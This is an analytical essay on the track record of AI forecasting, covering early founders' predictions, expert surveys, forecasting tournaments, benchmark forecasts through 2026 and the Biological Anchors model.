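Most of the dates in that table lie in the future, but researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the early deadlines passed decades ago. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, gave a banquet address written with his colleague Allen Newell. The published address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes. It predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that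 Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, qualitative statements about such programs.

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Its deadline was November 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion Garry Kasparov until 1997, about 30 years late. The music prediction is much harder to score, because Simon didn't say which critics had to be impressed, and he told his audience that a computer in Illinois was already composing music that a competent judge found interesting. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge.

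Chess also turned out to be a poor guide to general intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts (2016) quotes an account that says the field's first researchers believed a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Someone who had correctly forecast that a machine would beat the world chess champion in 1997 would still have learned little about when AGI would arrive.

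Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was also 1997, and the prediction failed. A more famous but less reliable quotation comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article that quotes Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him, including a researcher's complaint that Darrach had invented quotations and described robot demonstrations that never took place.

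The mathematician I. J. Good is a better example because he forecast the same sort of event several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that would set off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, and even his stated ranges were too early.

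Sceptics made mistakes too. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have, but computers now translate well enough for everyday use. Popular accounts often claim that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said a computer would never play good chess. Deep Blue proved that prediction wrong, but it's unclear whether Dreyfus made it. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and warns that many sources badly misrepresent it. He found its criticisms of the AI methods of the time largely correct.

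Optimists' mistakes also come to light sooner. A forecast of "within ten years" fails after ten years, while "not for fifty years" can stand for up to fifty, and "never" has no deadline. A list of failed predictions will therefore contain too many optimistic ones, even if both sides are equally bad at forecasting.

In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks these experts "did pretty well", since their most common answer was more than 50 years. That seems generous, because about 59% expected human-level AI by 2022. The median respondent was therefore too early, though far less so than Minsky.

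### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such predictions as a group. It draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 included some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a predictor gave a range, the stated year if a predictor gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's date for a group of experts. When people had predicted something slightly below human level, or well above it, he used their dates unchanged. He also had to decide what phrases such as "during this century" meant.

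Taking midpoints makes the predictions comparable, but it discards the ranges needed to test calibration. It can also make predictions look more clustered than they were.

The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This range accounted for 21 of 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added no visible value, and that recent predictions might have the same biases as the failed ones.

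Past predictions give little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which the predictor's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 47 years away. Failed predictions will therefore be fairly short-range whatever reasoning produced them, and there are only fifteen of them.

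The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had a column for how each prediction was justified, but none for whether the predictor was an expert. One of the justifications was "expert authority", a label given to 62 predictions. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date could thus count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and at least three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data led to the false conclusion.

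Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People trying to build AGI chose the 10–25 year range twice as often as other AI researchers did. This difference doesn't show which group was right, because AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

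### How biased is the sample?

Grace's group, AI Impacts, tried to estimate how much such selection matters. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that using voluntary statements instead of surveys makes the median date less than a decade earlier, and that asking groups selected for optimism makes it around two decades earlier. The evidence is rough. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* describes a "very cursory" comparison in which surveys gave dates 0 to 23 years later than public statements by similar people.

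These figures measure how much the groups' forecasts differ, not their accuracy, because nobody knows the true date. If AGI arrives in 2028, the groups that AI Impacts considers optimistic will have been closest. The figures are useful for comparing an interview with a survey, but they don't justify adding 20 years to every AGI researcher's forecast.

The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from an edited version of it and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists, and 23 from one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992, when most AI researchers had become cautious after the early disappointments. Most early AI papers gave no date, so most early researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky.

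Optimistic predictions also brought more prestige. In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), Richard Bellman, a mathematician who criticized Simon's address, offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism" that told them never to make negative predictions.

We can conclude from a sample like this that several leading researchers were badly wrong, and that most individual predictions must be far off because they contradict each other. We can't use it to estimate how often AI researchers in general are wrong, or by how much. The clustering around 20 years is suspicious, and Open Philanthropy (2016) noted that the median forecast seemed to have moved about one year later with each passing year. But AI Impacts found little evidence that a bias towards 20 years was the cause.

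### Scoring the 2016 survey

Measuring accuracy properly requires asking many people the same questions in advance and counting all the answers. AI Impacts did this in 2016 with a survey that 352 AI researchers answered. It included questions about when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. For each task, researchers gave the dates by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would be able to do it.

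In February 2023, Patrick Levermore checked the survey's median answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of trying, so Levermore looked at forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed an extra year for a public demonstration. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones.

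To work out how many the experts had expected, he estimated a probability for each milestone and added them up:

$$4(0.05)+14(0.15)+6(0.30)+5(0.55)+2(0.80)+1(0.90)\approx 9.$$

These probabilities are rough because the experts gave only three estimates per milestone. If a milestone had a 10% chance of being reached by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10, its chance by year 5.5 was somewhere between 10% and 50%. Taking the lowest possible probability for every milestone gives an expected total of about 6, and taking the highest gives about 17. Ten is well inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include 7 and 15 too.

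For his calibration curve, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three points and compared it with the share of milestones that had happened. His table of verdicts gives these counts:

| Experts' probability by early 2022 | Milestones | Judged to have happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

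Milestones that experts considered more likely did come true more often. Rounding every forecast in the second row down to 10% makes the experts look too cautious, since 30% of those milestones came true. The upper end of the curve depends on very few milestones. Three of the seven in the third row (43%) came true. If the seven had been independent and each had a 60% chance, three or fewer would have come true 29% of the time, so this result isn't good evidence of overconfidence. The single poker milestone is almost no evidence of how well calibrated forecasts of 90% are.

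Levermore also gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21, though another copy of his post gives 0.19 without explaining the difference. Applying his rounding rule to his table gives 0.21, which beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But someone who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, could have said 31% every time and scored 0.215. On this measure, the experts judged the overall pace of progress well, but there's less evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

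Levermore does offer some evidence that they knew. When he randomly swapped the forecasts between milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. But this was only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 under the same rounding rule. He also found that making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29.

These results depend on Levermore's verdicts about which milestones were achieved. His 90% interval for the number achieved was 7 to 15. Scott Alexander graded the same list separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted 11. Their totals differed because Alexander thought AI could write a good high-school history essay and Levermore didn't. Changing that one verdict raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. Five such changes would raise it to 0.34, much worse than the score from always forecasting 50%.

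The wording of the questions also affected these forecasts. Researchers gave a 50% chance of AI composing a top-forty song within ten years when asked for a date, but 27.5% when asked directly about the ten-year period. Levermore scored only the answers given as dates. By mid-2026 the researchers' 50% date had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, compared with 8 when he scored them, so the same list could now be a much better test.

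### Luck or skill?

Alexander compared the experts' 50% dates with what happened and found six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling". He then looked at the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions, and found that nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later.

That tally is partly an artefact. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024, so no forecast could yet have been too early. The researchers still did badly, giving eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. Some had been reached before the survey, including the poker milestone, which an AI reached in 2019 and the researchers expected in 2027. They may have assumed they had misunderstood those questions. But ChatGPT came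 out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that people tend to give similar waiting times whenever they are asked. If they always say "about six years" for a hard-sounding task, they will be right when the task happens to be six years away and wrong when it is three months away. The evidence partly supports him. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later, whereas constant waiting times would have moved it six. The good result in 2016 was therefore probably part skill and part luck. The same kind of system also mastered several language tasks at about the same time, so the survey contains fewer than 32 independent tests.

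Famous failed predictions are compatible with a good survey result because the two come from different samples. Suppose researchers' forecasts for a milestone are spread evenly over the next 60 years and it arrives after 30, so their median is exactly right. If only the quarter who expected it within 15 years published their predictions, every published prediction would be wrong, and a historian who read them would think the whole field had expected the milestone too early.

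The tasks were different too. Simon and Minsky were forecasting machines that could match most of human thought, decades before anyone knew how to build them, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 were forecasting specific tasks that were often only a few years away. Those researchers also forecast human-level AI, with a median of 2056, about 40 years ahead. Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, and found none.

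## How accurate have forecasts one to four years ahead been?

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast AI results one to four years ahead, and many of the deadlines have passed. Most questions concern benchmarks, sets of problems researchers use to compare AI systems. Many forecasters also gave ranges, so we can check whether the outcomes fell inside them.

### The MATH surprise

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, started a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The entrants came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

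The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score reached 50.3%, close to what they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the score was about 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. Their forecasts were more accurate on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower in classifying images altered to fool the system.

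The MATH forecast of 12.7% counted as too low only because of when one result was announced. On 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, the developers of an AI system called Minerva announced that it had raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If they had waited a day, the forecast would have counted as too high, even though it was far below what AI could do that summer.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look too confident. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result without the limit. He didn't think his MATH interval would have included the result even then. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026 with no limit on the range. The actual score in 2022 was already at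 about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 a year ahead. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both consistent with a sensible forecast. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result inside their range but again put MMLU far too low. Sarma and colleagues rank Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated, though two questions are weak evidence for a ranking.

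*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, claims that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters did. Steinhardt had the same impression in 2022, but mostly from informal conversations, since few experts had registered predictions. A year later he could compare experts' written forecasts with the generalists', and the experts' looked better. He suspected that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and that people think harder when they have to write down a number.

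### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected numerical forecasts from a larger group of 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that have resolved.

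Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that AI achieved on MATH, 7.2% to the one on MMLU, and 20.1% to the one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. AI experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

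If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the one achieved, well-calibrated forecasters should average about 50% over many questions. Over these four, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The experts therefore underestimated the results but left reasonable room for surprises, while the superforecasters left much less.

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were worse still. They were 95% confident that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%, apparently because they hadn't taken account of Minerva. They raised their forecasts in the final round, and the experts' final median was 80%. The record was 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The Metaculus crowd's last forecast was 95%, but it can't be used to judge the crowd's foresight, because the question stayed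 open until the day it resolved and forecasters could look up the score by then.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group didn't beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical member's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Many questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

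The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times too high. So the low AI forecasts don't reflect a general pessimism about technology.

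### Errors that cancel out

Metaculus has a longer record on AI that covers more than benchmarks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about benchmarks, compute, the number of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023.

The analysis checks where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If $F_i$ is the distribution for question $i$ and $x_i$ is the outcome, then

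$$u_i = F_i(x_i)$$

is the share of the crowd's probability that lay below the outcome. For a well-calibrated crowd, the values of $u$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the crowd has expected too little.

The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in compute and in the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though that could easily be chance. The underestimates and overestimates cancelled out, so the values across all the questions were spread evenly, with no sign of bias. A forecaster can therefore look well calibrated on AI as a whole while making a consistent error on each kind of question.

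Some of these questions have little to do with AI progress. Several of the compute questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. But when the crowd expected too much, its misses were large. The outcome fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, although the second range would contain four times as many outcomes if the forecasts were well calibrated.

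Metaculus also gives each forecast a log score. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the question's allowed range as equally likely scores 0. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's questions that ask for a date or a quantity. If the site uses natural logarithms, the crowd typically gave the true value about twice as much probability on the AI questions as a forecast scoring 0 would ($e^{0.70} \approx 2$), and nearly nine times as much across all date and quantity questions.

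This comparison probably makes the AI forecasts look worse than they were. A question with a very wide allowed range makes the know-nothing forecast easy to beat, so scores on different sets of questions aren't quite comparable. On an earlier set of AI questions, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77, but only 11 of those questions asked for a date or a quantity. Encouragingly, the crowd's forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

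### Forecasts for 2025

The most detailed test so far is AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part while the survey was open, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The research group Epoch AI later compared the forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes.

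On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The close match was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 system had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other in the combined median.

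The forecasters also started from OpenAI's own figure, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored only 18.7%. On those tests, the record rose by 22 percentage points during the year, while a forecaster who started from the survey's 24% and predicted 40% expected a rise of 16 points.

The median forecast was also close on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research skills, at 1.1 compared with a result of 1.13. A score of 1 represents the level of human experts. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which the survey's notes implied were impossible.

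The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny. Respondents overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%.

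Differences in percentage points can be misleading because a score can't exceed 100%. A common adjustment is to measure progress from a score $s_0$ to a score $s_1$ in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} - \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

On this scale, progress on Cybench was about 1.9 times as fast as the median forecast. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was half as fast as the median forecast, if we start from o3's 71.7%. Proportionally, the miss on SWE-bench Verified was about as large as the miss on Cybench, though it was small in percentage points.

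The forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. Respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old estimate for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the growth they expected, about 3.4 times, would have raised it to roughly $22 billion. The old estimate therefore explains about 40% of the miss. The rest is because revenue grew faster than they expected, by nearly five times in a year.

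Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was 0.625%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. Respondents were right that concern would rise, but overestimated how much.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its systems were in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three went up. This gives a Brier score of

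$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.70^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

slightly worse than always saying 50%. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score that forecast. A company's decision about its own ratings isn't quite the same as a fact about its systems, and some respondents had tried to guess how willing OpenAI would be to report the danger.

### Were the ranges wide enough?

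Between 111 and 149 respondents per question also gave 80% intervals. The outcome fell within 87% of these intervals for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions was 77%, close to the 80% expected if forecasters are well calibrated.

That average is limited evidence because it covers only seven outcomes. If revenue had merely tripled, many more intervals would have contained it and the forecasters would have looked too cautious. The people who chose to give an interval may also have been more careful than the rest. Still, these results don't support the claim that people's ranges for AI are generally far too narrow, at least for forecasts one year ahead.

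In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini suggests that his readers were probably overconfident. He asked them for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. The deadlines haven't passed, so he could only look at how the answers were distributed, but this can sometimes reveal overconfidence before the outcomes are known. For example, if no single value lies inside more than 60% of people's 90% intervals for a question, at least 40% of those intervals will be wrong whatever happens.

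### Forecasts for 2026

The LEAP panel's first results for 2026 resemble those from the XPT. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

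A reader's comment on that post gives a good reason not to make too much of this miss. The test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and 14% would have meant about two, so the difference was about three problems. Four earlier systems had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. The latest published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months, matching METR's original estimate of the trend. A doubling every four months would put the horizon at 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

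The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. That figure had already passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two medians, with more than seven months left. If the final figure is much higher, part of the experts' error will have been underestimating AI's abilities at the time of the survey, which were already greater than the latest published figure suggested.

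The panel may also prove to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the published summary made superforecasters sound more bullish than they were. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie, which is short of the predicted win but came well before 2028.

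Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are a useful test of individual accuracy because she is one of the better forecasters in the field. She came third in the 2025 survey, although she later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

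The longest horizon was about five hours in January, and Opus 4.6 raised it to about 12 in February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded on 5 March that her forecast was much too conservative. She was more impressed by the model's results on long tasks than by the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain. Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

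Cotra changed her mind, but her original forecast has not yet been shown to be wrong. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", which is consistent with her original range, and considered its later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average chance of 68% that the published horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32. They also gave about a 40% chance that nobody would be able to settle the question. Cotra's January forecast may well have been too conservative, even if nobody can prove it.

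### Is there a direction of error?

The table below collects the main results. For the XPT, it gives the chance that each group assigned to the result that occurred.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Far upper tail |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH result | 9.3% chance (superforecasters), 21.4% (experts) | Happened | – |
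| XPT, 2022 | MMLU result | 7.2%, 25% | Happened | – |
| XPT, 2022 | QuALITY result | 20.1%, 43.5% | Happened | – |
| XPT, 2022 | Olympiad gold standard | 2.3%, 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | – |
| Metaculus, questions commissioned in 2019 | 69 questions on AI | Varied | Mean log score 0.70, against 2.17 site-wide | No overall bias |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 80% intervals held the outcome |
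| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86%, perhaps based on an earlier result of 66.3% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| AI Digest survey | Americans most worried about technology | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |
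| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | – |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | – |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | No reliable figure; her guess in March was over 100 hours | 20th–80th percentile: 15–40 hours |

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. An exception is Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), a question about the hardest part of QuALITY. The crowd's median forecast was 80.6, but the best score by January 2025 was 69.7, below the bottom of the crowd's 50% range. Perhaps AI systems could have scored higher, but a score only counts if somebody runs a system on the benchmark and publishes the result.

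Across that question, LiveCodeBench Pro, the four questions in Steinhardt's first round, the four in the XPT and the five in the 2025 survey, 12 of the 15 results were above the median forecast. If the questions were independent and the forecasts unbiased, 12 or more would be above the median less than 2% of the time. But some of the 12 were only slightly above it, and MATH, MMLU and QuALITY each appear twice.

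The forecasts also seem to have improved. The 2021 forecast for MATH was off by nearly 38 percentage points after one year, whereas the 2025 survey's forecasts were off by less than 13 points on every benchmark scored as a percentage except Cybench. However, the 2025 respondents were different people and may just have been more bullish than Hypermind's forecasters. A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions, which Open Philanthropy summarises, even found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster AI progress than occurred.

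There is much less evidence for the other two patterns. The claim that forecasters underestimate revenue rests mainly on one year of unusually fast growth, and the claim that they overestimate public reaction rests on one poll question. Both are plausible, but testing them will take more years of data.

### Three objections

One objection is that people write forecasting questions about benchmarks on which scores will soon rise quickly. A benchmark on which every system scores zero for ten years isn't much use, so researchers try to build tests that are hard but that systems can make progress on. Scores on a new benchmark often rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an older language test, they rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

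This is a good reason not to treat surprising benchmark scores as evidence that all AI progress is faster than expected. But the forecasters knew which benchmark they were forecasting and could have allowed for a jump, so it doesn't excuse them. Still, the jump on MATH wasn't obvious in advance. When Steinhardt's group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

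Another objection is that the questions are correlated, like those in the 2016 survey. If $n$ questions all have the same correlation $\rho$ with each other, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the four XPT results are worth 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand such questions would be worth only two. Nobody knows the true correlation. It was probably lower in the 2025 survey, where respondents were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified in the same year.

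The superforecasters were clearly wrong about MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, but those misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias. All three could come from one mistake about language models, which the forecasters may since have corrected.

People also choose whether to take part. The respondents to the 2025 survey mostly followed AI Digest, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They probably expected faster progress than most people but still underestimated revenue by almost half, so a random sample of the public would probably have done worse.

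Self-selection can also produce the opposite error. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public predictions about that year and finds that most overestimated AI's capabilities, though its author acknowledges that optimists are more likely to publish. Some AI Futures Project staff also overestimated progress in the 2025 survey. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo's worst result relative to other respondents was on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

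On the survey's benchmark questions, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than those who expected it later, but were almost as accurate. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.39$).

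## How have the best-known models and scenarios fared?

A model or scenario contains many forecasts, so it can be right about most of its inputs and still give the wrong date. A survey answer about a benchmark is simpler to judge because it forecasts only one number.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Nobody can score that date yet, but we can check the trends she used to reach it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks them using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch's projections from companies' plans.

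Cotra was close on how much companies would be willing to spend on training AI and how quickly compute would get cheaper. She more or less predicted the huge build-out of data centres that followed. But she didn't allow for companies running each training job for longer, so the compute used in the largest runs grew somewhat faster than she expected.

Her main mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms. She expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they made it about 3 times as efficient. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 that she and Davidson expected. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that error on a log scale.

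An error in a growth rate compounds. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the largest training run in 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}.$$

This is about 22 years if $g$ is 3.6 and under 12 years if $g$ is 10.7. Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2043, but it gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's growth rates.

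Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper with six data points. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can directly optimise a simple benchmark but not a system nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been well short of 3 times a year. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

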